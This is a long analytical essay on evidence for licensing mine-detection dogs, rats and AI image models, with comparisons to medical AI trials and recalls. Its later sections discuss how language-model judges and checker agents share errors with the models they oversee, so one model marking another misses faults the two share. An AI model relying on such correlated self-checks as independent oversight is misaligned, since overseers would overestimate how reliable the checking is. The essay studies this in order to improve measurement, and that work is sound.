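Trevelyan (2000) reports in *Quality Standards for Demining* that the UN and its agencies had adopted a 99.6 percent standard for how thorough clearance had to be. When the paper was written, critics had been attacking the standard for two years and the UN was redrafting it. Mansfield (2001), in *The International Mine Action Standards (IMAS)*, says the review of the 1997 first edition began in October 1999. It is unclear why the figure was 99.6 rather than 99 or 99.9, and Trevelyan found "little intellectual foundation" in the literature for a new standard either.

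If the figure means that deminers must remove 996 of every 1,000 mines, nobody can check it in a real minefield, because nobody knows how many mines were there. The authority does know the number on a test site, but a team would have to find 748 targets without a miss for the authority to be 95 percent confident that the team met the standard.

GICHD's *A Review of External Post-Clearance Inspection in Mine Action* (2012) explains that the working group took the method for the replacement standard from one used to inspect goods on production lines. Inspectors search a sample of the cleared land again, and no more than 0.35 percent of the square metres may fail. The resulting 99.65 percent is a share of the ground, while the old figure, though similar, was apparently a share of the mines.

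A limit of 0.35 percent allows 35 bad square metres in a hectare, which could mean 35 mines. When the proposed limit was 0.3 percent, Trevelyan pointed out that most minefields in Afghanistan had fewer mines than that before clearance began. A contractor could have met the limit in those minefields without clearing any mines.

The inspections also found few mines. In 2010, five countries spent 5.9 million dollars inspecting 7.1 million square metres and found about six. GICHD recommended a complete revision of the inspection standard.

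The current definition of cleared land, which Keeley quotes in a 2026 article, contains no percentage and covers all specified hazards. This is the right aim, but no sample can prove that it has been achieved. GICHD had already conceded in the 2005 study that full clearance was far from universal, and argued that the field should openly accept some tolerable level of risk.

Trevelyan instead started from the number of remaining mines that people would accept. Using Afghan records, Trevelyan put the acceptable level there at between one mine per ten hectares and one per hectare. The estimate is rough, since it assumes that deminers were removing 99 percent of mines and that the result was safe enough, but it gives a justifiable pass mark. If a field has ten mines per hectare and one search has to bring it down to that range, the search must find between 90 and 99 percent of them. To show this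 with 95 percent confidence and no misses, the authority would need 29 targets for the 90 percent mark and 299 for the 99 percent mark.

Trevelyan also had a cheap way of supplying targets for people with metal detectors. A supervisor would throw 200 small numbered pieces of metal into the minefield ahead of the deminers and later count how many they returned. Trevelyan calculated that if they returned all of them, the supervisor could be 90 percent sure that they had covered 99 percent of the ground. The formula for the upper bound gives almost the same answer. Another 40 or 50 targets, placed deeper, would measure how far down the detectors worked.

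A test for dogs would need targets that smell of explosive, and a target thrown in on the morning of the test would also smell of the person who threw it. This may be partly why dogs have been measured this way less often. Keeley's article still calls for independent research to establish a repeatable way of measuring how many mines a dog finds.

### One large test for every copy

A long test becomes practical when every copy of a model can share it. If 200 survey teams use the same version with the same settings, a test on 748 known munitions requires fewer than four per team. The group result also applies to each copy, because identical copies have the same miss rate on the same photographs, whereas one of the 14 Cambodian rats could have been a poor detector despite the group's result.

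The test needs that many separate munitions, though, and 748 photographs of the same 27 would not be enough. UNDP's 2024 drone trial in Ukraine had 27 targets. If a team had found them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would still have been just over 10 percent overall and 28 percent for the nine buried targets. Requiring separate results for each kind of target and ground also increases the total quickly. A licence that covers five munitions on three kinds of ground has 15 combinations, and showing a miss rate below 5 percent for each requires 885 targets in total.

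A large number of photographs can make a poor selection look convincing. Suppose a model misses 1 percent of munitions on bare ground and 40 percent in tall grass, and survey teams encounter equal numbers of each. Its miss rate in the field is then 20.5 percent. If the examiner photographs only bare ground and the model misses ten of 1,000 munitions, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. With 100 misses in 10,000, it narrows to between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. The extra 9,000 munitions make the examiner more certain of a miss rate that is about a twentieth of the real one. Testing the model on 100 munitions in tall grass would have revealed the problem, because it would have missed about 40 of them.

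Retests need tighter limits for software than for dogs. An organisation has a limited number of dogs and takes months to train another, whereas a developer can produce 20 slightly different versions of a model in a week. Suppose each version misses 5 percent of munitions and must find 59 out of 59 to pass. Each then has about a 5 percent chance of passing, but if their misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 63 percent. The developer can then sell that version as having found every target. The authority should count every submission and use new targets for each.

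### Fixing the endpoints before the trial

The developer of image software can trade misses against false alarms by changing the confidence threshold. If it chooses the threshold after seeing the test results, it can pick whichever setting happened to suit those images. The pass marks also need to be set before the test, because a company whose model missed too many targets could otherwise claim that the trial was meant to measure false alarms.

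Medical trials prevent this by setting endpoints in advance, meaning the results the trial will measure and the levels they must reach. A well-known early example for AI is the trial of IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, without a doctor reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports that the trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in the United States. Independent specialists graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and their grades served as the map of the targets.

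The endpoints required the software to detect more than 85 percent of people with more than mild disease and correctly clear more than 82.5 percent of the others, so the developer could not have passed by flagging nearly everyone or nearly no one. The software detected 87.2 percent and correctly cleared 90.7 percent. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in April 2018.

The 95 percent interval for the disease detection rate ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true rate may have been below the 85 percent mark even though the result passed. Only 198 of the 819 people analyzed had the disease at the level that counted, and the other 621 provided no information about misses. Likewise, adding empty boxes to a demining test improves the estimate of the dog's false alarm rate but not of how many mines it would miss.

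An authority that wanted stronger evidence could require the lower end of the interval, rather than the measured rate, to meet the pass mark. Developers would then have a reason to pay for larger trials, because more cases narrow the interval. If only the measured rate counts, a small trial costs little and a model below the mark can pass by chance. A model whose true detection rate is 80 percent has an 11 percent chance of finding ten targets out of ten.

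The endpoints must also cover photographs that the software cannot read. IDx-DR gave a result for 96.1 percent of the people it should have been able to assess, and the trial had a pass mark for this too. Without one, a developer could improve the other two scores by setting the software to give no result in difficult cases. A mine authority could treat a photograph with no result like ground where a handler has withdrawn a dog, and not count it as searched.

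## Whether test results predict performance in the field

A blind test with enough targets can show how well an animal searched one site on one day. Licensing relies on the animal doing about as well in other places for months afterwards. A direct check would compare licensed animals' test scores with the number of mines they later missed at work, but nobody knows that number. The available studies are therefore indirect. One tested dogs on the same buried mines in different seasons, and another compared a certification test with staged searches that were closer to real work. In Mozambique, people with metal detectors rechecked ground that rats had searched.

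### The Afghan trial

McLean and colleagues designed their trial near Kabul to find out why dogs miss some mines. In spring 2002 they buried 114 mines, at depths from the surface to 25 centimetres, on an abandoned golf course that had since been a battlefield. The eight types ranged from small anti-personnel mines with 30 grams of explosive to anti-vehicle mines with about six kilograms. Working dogs searched the site in October 2002 and in April, June, July and September 2003. The 39 dogs had a total of 539 chances to find a mine.

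The researchers wanted the dogs to miss some mines so that they could compare the misses with the finds. They sent one dog over each strip of ground instead of the usual two, and made the dogs work longer than normal. More than half of the mines lay deeper than 13 centimetres, some were types that dogs were thought to find difficult, and the ground was already contaminated with explosive. McLean and colleagues therefore warn readers not to use the results to argue about how reliable working dogs are. In a later article on the same trial, *Environmental Determinants of Landmine Detection by Dogs*, Sargisson, McLean and colleagues (2012) describe the dogs as following normal operating procedures, which could mislead readers who have not read the full report.

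In other ways the trial was easier than real work. Some mines had lost plugs or seals when people made them safe, so they leaked more scent than live mines would. The researchers counted any indication within two metres of a mine as a find, although Afghan deminers at the time searched only one metre in each direction. They also left out mines that a dog never came within a metre of, so a gap in the search did not count as a miss, although it would in a minefield.

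| Factor | Effect on how often dogs found mines |
|---|---|
| Month | 78% in October 2002, lowest in April and June 2003, 60% in September 2003 |
| Depth | Best on the surface, lower but similar from 7.5 to 25 cm |
| Mine type | Larger mines easier; the small Type 72 hardest; the TC-6 hard for its size |
| Plants over the mine | Worse under dense cover; thorny or strong-smelling plants made no difference |
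| Temperature and wind | No effect within the range in the trial |
| Search speed and height of the dog's nose | No effect |

The fall from 78 to 60 percent matters most for licensing. The mines stayed where they were, and a 12-month licence issued after the October trial would still have been valid in September. Nearly all the dogs were different each time, which could explain some of the change. But when Sargisson and colleagues compared the scores of individual dogs, the October scores were still clearly better than those from every other month.

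The average effect of depth did not hold for every mine. Dogs found far fewer PMN anti-personnel mines as depth increased, but the Type 72 was about equally hard to find at any depth, and the YM-1 was easier to find when it was deeper. A good result with one type of mine at 15 centimetres is therefore weak evidence about another type at the same depth. This supports the rule that limits a dog's licence to munitions it has met in training or testing.

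The TC-6, an Italian anti-vehicle mine, provides the best sign that the trial predicted performance in the field. It holds about as much explosive as the other anti-vehicle mines, but the soil above it contained much less TNT, and dogs found it less often. After teams using dogs and other scent-based methods had searched the road from Kabul to Kandahar in 2003, 22 of the 31 reports of missed mines involved TC-6s. This fits the trial result, but the TC-6 may just have been the most common mine on the road. We would also need to know how many TC-6s the teams found to tell whether they missed an unusual share of them.

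The dogs searched at about the same speed and held their noses at about the same height whether they found a mine or missed it, so an examiner may learn little about a dog's miss rate from how carefully it seems to search. But handlers affected the results. Some led a dog away because it was taking too long over a spot, which turned a likely find into a miss. Others tugged the lead to make the dog sit, sometimes too far from the mine for the indication to count.

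### Rain, humidity and false alarms

Heavy rain fell shortly before the April and June trials, after several years of drought. The dogs did about equally badly in both months, although laboratories detected explosive chemicals in the soil above only 20 percent of the mines in April and nearly all of them in June. McLean and colleagues think that the dogs had too little scent to find in April and too much of it in the wrong places in June. Water had carried explosive down drainage channels, so a dog could smell a mine without being able to locate it.

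An examiner would probably have recorded the same low score in both months, without being able to tell from it which problem the dog had. A dog that cannot smell a mine in wet soil may need more training on wet ground. If the dog smells the mine but sits three metres downhill, the deminers need to search a larger area. The Afghan programme enlarged its search area after the April trial. Sargisson and colleagues also suggest retraining and relicensing dogs after unusual weather.

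Time of day also seemed to matter, as the dogs found on average 70 percent of mines in the first hour of work and 56 percent later in the morning. The researchers explain that the early sun dries the dew and releases scent collected overnight. After that, humid air makes the dogs' moist breath less effective at lifting scent from dust, and the dogs improve as the air dries. Tiredness does not explain the drop, because half of the dogs began their first search in the second hour.

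This finding is weaker than the one about rain. Humidity accounted for only about a tenth of the variation after the first hour, and the researchers looked for the pattern after a broader analysis had found no effect from humidity. Still, dogs tested just after sunrise may do better than they would over a whole morning.

The trial also produced many false alarms. Of all the dogs' indications, 62 percent in October and 83 percent in April were more than two metres from any mine. In the summer trials, soil sampled at some of the false-alarm sites contained about as much TNT as the soil above mines the dogs had found, and more than the soil above mines they had missed. By June, more than a hundred red marks had also appeared on the ground. The soil there was rich in explosive, and dogs indicated at over half of the marks in each of the later trials, although only about eight lay above a mine.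 Many of the false alarms were therefore correct responses to explosive where there was no mine.

False alarms reduce the amount of work a dog saves. On one strip in April, a dog found all four mines but gave 11 false alarms. Under the enlarged search rule, deminers would have had to clear up to 192 of the strip's 320 square metres by hand, so the dog would have saved them little work. A dog could easily pass a test on clean soil and then be almost useless on an old battlefield, even if its ability had not changed.

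Some false alarms had more to do with the trial. A few handlers thought the aim was to find every mine no matter what, and pressed their dogs so hard on each search line that the dogs gave indications where there was nothing. These handlers might have behaved differently in a minefield, where each indication means more digging for their colleagues.

### Certification against realistic searches

Karpinsky and colleagues more directly compared a test with conditions closer to real work. Their 56 American explosives-dog teams completed the searches in a national certification standard and a set of staged scenarios, at an office building, a university and a prison. For certification, the dogs searched rooms, vehicles, parcels, luggage and a line of boxes. The scenarios included piles of suitcases, car interiors, a large outdoor area and people carrying bags, and some used much smaller amounts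 of explosive than the certification did.

The standard requires a team to find at least 90 percent of the targets with a false alert rate below 10 percent. The best team found 88 percent, with 6 percent false alerts, and most found less than 70 percent. These were working teams that already held other certificates, so passing one certification was a poor predictor of passing another.

The teams' average results on the certification and in the scenarios were similar at the office building and the university, but at the prison the teams did significantly better on the certification. An authority with only the prison certification scores would have overestimated how well those teams handled more realistic searches.

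The individual results suggest that mostly the same teams did well in both parts, which similar averages alone would not show. The eight teams that found at least 70 percent of the certification targets averaged 79 percent on the certification and 86 percent in the scenarios. The weakest teams on one part were usually weak on the other. Two teams were clear exceptions, finding no more than half of the certification targets but 100 and 80 percent of those in the scenarios.

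Karpinsky and colleagues conclude that the certification may predict how well teams do at work. Four of the eight strong teams found every target in the scenarios. But there were at most seven targets over the two days, and a team that finds 79 percent of targets would find all seven about one time in five.

The scenarios were also staged searches, with the same evaluators on the same days, so they could not show how a team works in an ordinary week.

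Results also changed sharply from one day to the next. At the office building, detection of one explosive rose from 28 to 74 percent between the first and second days, and detection of another rose from 8 to 50 percent. At the prison, detection of a third fell from 92 to 35 percent. When scores can change this much in a day, a single test cannot predict the next year's performance very precisely. The teams that improved probably did so partly by learning, since evaluators told them after each alert whether they were right, and several of the explosives are hard to obtain for training.

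### The sealed-parcel study

Teams had the most trouble with parcels. At the office building, where packing tape held the boxes shut, only 5 percent of the teams found one of the explosives on the first day, compared with 70 percent at the university, where the flaps were only folded. *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* (Bunker, Calabrese and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with 13 certified teams in Texas and Florida. Each team searched ten taped boxes full of packing material, one with 50 grams of the plastic explosive C4 and one with 50 grams of TNT.

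The teams found seven of the 26 targets, or 27 percent. The researchers then put the same amounts of explosive in plastic boxes with holes in the lid. Only five of the 13 teams had found the C4 in the parcels, but all 13 found it in the boxes, so the dogs plainly knew the smell. Only two teams found the TNT in the boxes, which suggests that many dogs did not recognise it well or could not smell it at that strength.

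The dogs' sniffing habits probably explain the C4 result. Trainers who watched the earlier study saw dogs push their noses at the top of a box or sniff quickly along it, which works when the flaps are loose. But scent from a taped box comes out mainly at the seams and corners. A dog trained on boxes with loose flaps could pass a test that used the same kind of box and then miss a bomb in an ordinary parcel.

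Bunker and colleagues gave each dog less than half an hour of training, with some extra practice on TNT and then on boxes that released less and less scent. The teams then found 16 of 26 targets. Eight teams improved and none got worse, but false alarms also increased, perhaps because the dogs had learned to respond to fainter scents.

There was no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the training. In the earlier study, detection in taped boxes rose from 5 to 67 percent overnight without such training, though fewer teams took part on the second day. The more useful result for licensing is that, before the training, these teams missed almost three-quarters of the explosives in taped boxes despite holding thirteen certificates. Testing them on taped boxes would have exposed this weakness and required only a few rolls of tape.

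### Rats in Mozambique

Field results avoid the problem of unrealistic tests, but misses are much harder to count in the field. *Using trained Pouched Rats to detect land mines* (Poling, Beyene and colleagues, 2011) reports that APOPO's rats searched 93,400 square metres in Mozambique in 2009 and found 41 mines and 54 other explosive devices. People with metal detectors found no additional mines. The rats gave 0.33 false alarms per 100 square metres, or 33 per hectare, which is about a tenth of the rate in the invented example at the start of this reference.

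*Two Strategies for Landmine Detection by Giant Pouched Rats* (Poling, Cox and colleagues, 2010) gives larger figures for only the first nine months of 2009: 199,318 square metres, 75 mines and 62 other items. The two sets of figures cannot both cover all of the rats' work. The smaller area may be the part that people searched again.

The strength of the result depends on where the deminers searched. In APOPO's usual procedure at the time, two rats searched the ground in turn, and deminers used metal detectors only where at least one rat had indicated a mine. If the deminers did the same here, they had little chance of finding a mine that both rats had missed. The result is much stronger if they searched all of the ground.

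Suppose they did search everything, and that their detectors would have found any item the rats missed. With 95 items and no misses, the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is about 3 percent. For the 41 mines alone it is 7 percent. But metal detectors also miss things, and every item that both the rats and the detectors missed is absent from the count. The bound for all 95 items rises quickly if the detectors were poor at finding what the rats had missed:

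| Share of the rats' misses that the detectors would find | 95% upper bound on the rats' miss rate |
|---|---|
| All | 3% |
| Half | 6% |
| One in ten | 24% |

The last row could apply to mines with very little metal. In bad ground, a detector can miss even ordinary mines. A Mozambican accident record in DDAS (2001), a database of demining accidents, describes a deminer who worked with only a detector in dense vegetation, on rocky soil full of metal. He stepped on a PMN mine after returning to a lane he had cleared that morning.

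The Mozambican result is therefore good evidence that the rats did not miss large numbers of mines that a detector could find. However, it is for pairs of rats, so it provides little evidence about any one rat. It also cannot show that the licensing test picked the right rats, because rats that fail do not normally work in minefields and might have done just as well there.

A smaller experiment, described in a 2010 article by Poling and colleagues, gives some reason to suspect this. Eight rats in Tanzania were tested on mines that had been in the ground since 2001. Neither the trainers nor the observers knew where the mines were. Each rat took the test twice, once on a rope between two handlers and once on a pole held by one handler. Six rats found every mine both times. The other two each missed one mine in one of their tests, so they met the international standard in one test and failed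 it in the other.

The article's text gives 31 finds out of 33 mines for each method, but its table adds up to 33 out of 34. By the table's figures, the rats found 97 percent of the mines overall. If all eight rats were equally good, about two of the 16 tests would include a miss by chance, which matches the result. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that the two rats with a failed test were worse than the other six.

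### The dispute over animals' reliability

People who have worked with mine-detection animals disagree about what this kind of evidence justifies. The HALO Trust rejected dogs in 2003, and had already held a similar view by 1998, based on tests in 1992. HALO did not publish its 2003 conclusion, so outsiders could not check how it had tested the dogs. Its caution is still understandable, because an organisation that trusts its manual deminers has little reason to adopt a faster method whose miss rate it does not know.

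But the dogs' misses should be compared with those of other methods. McLean and colleagues point out that metal detectors, prodders and manual clearance also gave disappointing results in independent trials, and that people in demining often responded by insisting that their own experience had been better. The dogs in the Afghan trial did about as well as other methods had done in their trials, even though the dogs' task was deliberately difficult.

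GICHD's researchers also argue that a reliable dog may miss a mine because the scent is unreliable. Knowing whether the dog or the scent caused the miss helps a trainer decide what to correct, but a certifying authority has to count the miss whatever the cause.

The find rate in the Afghan trial changed greatly within a year, which gives some support to the Lebanon Mine Action Center's view that nobody can objectively assess how well an animal detects. But the researchers measured the change and traced part of it to rain, which counts against that view. Uncontrollable conditions also affect machines. Metal detectors do badly in iron-rich soil, and demining machines may be less reliable on hard or boggy ground. For both animals and machines, a test can objectively measure the detection rate under the test conditions, but the rate under other conditions remains uncertain.

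APOPO bases its case for rats on their field results, the tests they have passed, and their practical advantages. Rats are cheap to feed and house, and they rarely fall ill in Africa. Poling and colleagues acknowledge in the 2010 article that their experiment was small and did not take place under working conditions. The evidence is strong enough to justify using trained animals alongside other checks, but too weak to support a precise miss rate for any one animal. HALO and APOPO could both accept this and still disagree about whether to use the animals.

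### Medical AI after approval

Hospitals can more easily compare accuracy at approval with accuracy in use, because many patients eventually get a diagnosis that does not depend on the software. But much of the evidence still comes from recalls, in which manufacturers correct or withdraw faulty products. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration with its recall records up to November 2024. Nearly all the devices had been cleared through a route that does not require manufacturers to test them on patients first.

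Sixty of the devices, or 6.3 percent, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause, in 109 of the recalls, was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the proportion for all devices cleared by the same route. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the year of clearance and the medical specialty.

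This suggests that clearance let through faults that more testing might have caught, but it does not measure how accurate the devices were in use. A recall, like a report of a missed mine, happens only if somebody notices the problem, so software that misses one tumour in five may never be recalled. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but had 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but the companies' products may also be in more hospitals, where more people can find the faults.

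The first-year figure also needs some caution, because one device could have several recalls, and devices cleared shortly before the study ended had not been on sale long enough to have late ones. The study gives little reason to prefer one kind of validation over another. Recalled devices averaged 1.9 recalls if they had been tested on existing records, 2.0 if they had been tested in a forward-looking trial, and 3.4 if they had no reported validation.

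External validation is a better measure. Researchers test the software on patients from hospitals that had no part in developing it, and establish the diagnoses independently. The patients and scanners are new to the software, as wet soil was to the Afghan dogs. A good result at one hospital may not hold at another, so a licensing authority would want results from several, including some with older scanners or different kinds of patients.

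The diagnoses must also cover patients whom the software did not flag. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a tumour, and that the software flags 40 of them along with 60 healthy people. If doctors investigate only the 100 flagged patients, they will confirm 40 tumours but won't find the 10 that the software missed, just as deminers who dig only where a rat has scratched won't find the mines it missed.

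The hospital could estimate how many tumours the software missed by thoroughly examining 300 patients chosen at random from the 900 whom the software had passed. On average, about three of them would have a tumour. Scaling up to all 900 gives roughly ten missed tumours and a detection rate of about 80 percent. The estimate would be rough, because one tumour more or fewer in the sample would change it noticeably, but examining more patients would improve it. The method is much less practical in a minefield. If the animals had missed only one mine, deminers who searched a third of the ground again would probably not find it.

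## Searching the same ground twice

A licensing test has so few targets that even a perfect score cannot rule out a high miss rate, and a good dog can still perform badly on some days. Demining standards therefore do not normally let one animal clear land alone. When animals are the main search tool, IMAS 09.41 requires two different ADS units to search the ground before it counts as cleared. The standard allows exceptions, and one animal may be enough where another method covers the same ground. According to GICHD's 2012 review, for example, land counts as cleared if two accredited dogs have searched it, or if a machine has processed it and a second method has followed.

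The benefit of a second search depends on whether the second animal misses the same mines as the first.

### Two dogs and two search patterns

The Lebanon Mine Action Center requires the two dogs to search in different patterns, so that the second cannot follow the first one's path. A dog that followed the first one's trail would probably stop where the first had stopped and miss any mines the first had missed. A different pattern also brings the second dog to each bush and hollow from another side.

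The handler is harder to vary. In a South Sudanese team, the same person works both dogs and could skip the same corner both times.

A second dog also adds false alarms. The invented dog at the start of this reference gave about 333 false alarms in a hectare. If another dog gave as many, independently of the first, deminers would have about 650 places to investigate, roughly doubling the digging. Those places would cover up to a third of the hectare, so this would still be less work than digging all of it.

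A small trial in Mozambique shows how much several weak searches can achieve together. *Rats to the Rescue* (Verhagen, Weetjens and colleagues, 2006) describes how APOPO's rats searched five boxes in a real minefield beside the Limpopo railway in November 2003. Three rats searched each box. A deminer then checked all five boxes with a metal detector and a prodder and found 20 mines, each of which at least one rat had already found. Individually, the three experienced rats had found 75, 63 and 56 percent of the mines in their boxes. One young rat had found all four mines in its box, while another had found none of the same four.

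Three of the rats had searched the same 16 mines, and between them they found every one. If their misses had been independent, all three would have missed fewer than one of the 16 on average, so the result is about what independent misses would produce. The trial was too small to show much more, and it was easy in some ways. Erosion had exposed 12 of the 20 mines, and the mines lay so close together that an indication near one could also be near its neighbour. Searching 100 square metres also took nearly two hours with three rats, including the time to change animals, compared with 32 minutes with one.

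### How often both miss

Suppose each of two dogs misses a share *q* of mines. If their misses are independent, both miss a given mine with probability *q*². If their misses have correlation *r*, the probability is

*q*² + *r* *q*(1 − *q*)

This follows from scoring each dog 1 for a miss and 0 for a find. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both dogs miss, so its average is the probability that both miss. The correlation between the scores is the amount by which this probability exceeds *q*², divided by *q*(1 − *q*), the largest possible excess.

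For two dogs that each miss 10 percent of mines, the results are:

| Correlation *r* | Both dogs miss | Share of the first dog's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Even with a correlation of only 0.3, two dogs leave almost four times as many mines in the ground as they would if their searches were independent. The second dog is still well worth using, since it finds 63 percent of the mines the first one missed. But an authority that multiplied the two miss rates together would badly overestimate how well the pair performs.

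The same correlation between two detectors' failures raises their joint failure rate by a larger factor when each detector fails less often. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes a case in which two AI steps each fail 5 percent of the time. If the failures were independent, both steps would fail 0.25 percent of the time. With the measured correlation, an *r* of about 0.3, both fail 1.67 percent of the time, or 6.7 times as often. With the same *r* and a failure rate of 1 percent each, joint failures would be about 31 times as common as under independence.

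Two dogs' misses can be correlated even if neither dog influences the other. If no scent reaches the surface, neither has anything to smell. Dogs from one kennel may have trained on the same explosive samples and learned the same habits, like the explosives dogs that sniffed the tops of taped boxes when the scent was coming from the seams. Dense plants may keep both dogs away from the same patch of ground.

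Weather alone can produce a substantial correlation between two dogs' misses. The dog in the earlier example misses 2 percent of mines on dry days and 40 percent on damp days, which are equally common. If two such dogs search on the same day, 8 percent of mines get past both, compared with 4.4 percent if they search on days with unrelated weather. The best solution is to keep dogs off damp ground, but where nobody can tell which days are bad, it helps to send the second dog on a different day.

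If a mine never releases enough scent, a dog won't find it by searching again on another day. A metal detector might find it, and a dog might find a minimum-metal mine that the detector misses. Because the two methods fail for different reasons, searching once with each can leave fewer mines than searching twice with the better one.

### Walking on the searched ground

Lebanon also requires the handler to be willing to walk on the ground after the second search, but the walk would be weak evidence that the ground is clear. A handler who crossed a ten-metre box ten times would step on only a few percent of it, and most anti-vehicle mines do not go off under a person's weight.

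A refusal is much more informative. The handler has watched both searches and may know that a dog was tired, skipped a strip or lost interest near the end, which an inspector arriving the next day cannot see. But the handler cannot tell whether scent was reaching the surface, and the dogs in the Kabul trial moved much the same whether they found a mine or missed it. The handler's confidence is therefore better evidence that the dogs covered the ground than that they would have smelled everything in it.

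The incentive grows with the number of mines the handler expects. Suppose one box in 100 contains a mine, and walking across that box has a 5 percent chance of setting it off. If a pair of dogs misses half of all mines, the handler's risk of setting one off is one in 4,000 per box. If the pair misses a tenth, the risk is one in 20,000. A handler might accept either risk once, and so declare a badly searched box safe. But over 1,000 boxes the risks grow to about 22 and 5 percent, so a handler who expects to do this work for years has a strong reason to get rid of poor dogs.

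If a handler refuses to walk, someone must search the box again, which costs the employer money. A handler who fears losing the job may therefore agree to walk despite doubts, so the rule works only if organisations accept refusals without punishing the handler.

### Sampling cleared land

Some authorities also inspect part of the land after the demining organisation has finished. Afghanistan's standard on quality management, *Annex B to Article 4 Extension Request SWP 02.02* (2020), makes this the third part of the system, after accreditation and monitoring. Inspectors may use people, machines or a single animal, although manual deminers are typical. Lebanon lets organisations use dogs for their own checks on land they have searched by other means. A single animal is more acceptable for checking because it is not doing the main search, but it may be of little use where deminers have blown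 up mines and left residue in the soil.

About 14 of some 50 active mine action programmes inspected finished land in this way when GICHD reviewed the practice. The others relied on checking the organisations and their work. Sample size was meant to depend on the organisation's record, the planned use of the land and the size of the area. Under a similar rule in UNMAS's *Quality Management in Mine Action* (2016), checks in general should depend on how much the work matters for safety and how well the organisation's own quality system works.

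A clean sample is weak evidence that a particular field is free of mines. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a cleared field still contains a single mine. Inspectors search a tenth of the field with a method that never misses, and find nothing. The chance that the field contains a mine falls only to 9.1 percent, because a mine, if there was one, would probably be in the other nine-tenths. This is consistent with GICHD's conclusion that these inspections added "negligible" confidence.

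The inspectors' method can weaken the result further. According to GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, which covers improvised explosive devices, inspectors normally use the same procedures and equipment as the original search. This is fair to the organisation, since it judges the work by the standard the organisation had to meet. But a detector that could not respond to a mine during clearance will probably miss it again during inspection, so inspectors should use a different method if the aim is to find missed mines.

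Sampling is much better at catching a search that missed many mines. If a team left 30 mines scattered across a field, a careful search of a tenth of it would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Teams that do not know which part the inspectors will choose also have a reason to search the whole field properly.

The combined results from many fields are also informative. In 2010, inspectors in five countries found about six mines, or roughly one per 118 hectares inspected. Even if they missed half of the mines in their samples, the density would still be far below one per ten hectares, the strict end of Trevelyan's acceptable range. The inspections were costly, but they are reasonable evidence that clearance in those countries was good on average.

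### Two models with the same mistakes

If two copies of a mine-detection model search the same photograph with the same settings, *r* is 1 and the second copy adds nothing. Giving the second copy a photograph taken from another angle or on another day may help, as a similar change does with dogs, but both copies still lack whatever the model failed to learn.

Asking the same language model a question several times adds little, even though its answers can vary from one run to the next. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. When one model judged the same item repeatedly, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00. Taking the majority of three answers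 from one model barely improved the results.

Openly available models from different families did better, with an average correlation of about 0.6 on the items they should have rejected. This is a latent correlation, which describes the hidden scores that Li and Hai's statistical model assumes behind each yes or no. It is larger than the correlation between the errors, so it cannot go straight into the formula above. For two models that each miss 10 percent of bad items, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.32, and they would both miss the same 3.9 percent. Using a different model is better than asking the same one again, but the pair still misses about four times as many bad items as independent models would.

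In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between models' errors. Nine models from seven families judged how the sentences in a pair related to each other, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli calculates that the nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member 71.8 percent.

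Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Whether a mine is buried in a given spot is not open to interpretation, so the figure for mine detection could be lower. It could also be higher if every model has learned from similar photographs.

More accurate models seem to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. On one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. This does not measure how often both models are wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.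 The models tested are now old, but the pattern gives no reason to expect newer ones to make more varied mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. An authority that uses one model to mark another's test can therefore miss faults that the two models share.

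Failures can be even more closely linked when agents work in sequence. In one experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), one agent handed its work to another. The agents failed 39.4 and 37.2 percent of their missions, so if their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6 percent. Both failed on 36.3 percent, a correlation (*r*) of about 0.9. Bad handovers may explain part of this by spoiling the next agent's work. But two unconnected agents also tended to fail together, and changing the model reduced the correlation without removing it.

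An authority can measure the problem by testing both detectors on the same known targets. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes this for AI systems that check software, by planting faults in code and reporting the results separately for each type. A checker's mistakes might be independent of those made by the system that wrote the code when the fault is a memory error, but the same when it involves permissions. For mine detection, the authority could treat two models as one detector and count only the targets that both miss. It would need 299 targets without a joint miss to be 95 percent confident that the pair misses less than 1 percent.

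The rule for combining answers also matters. A majority vote works poorly for mines, because two detectors that missed a mine would outvote the one that found it. Li and Hai found that setting the number of votes required according to how serious each kind of error is lowered the average loss from 60.3 to 52.5 on their scale. Allowing for correlation lowered it only slightly more, to 50.8.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

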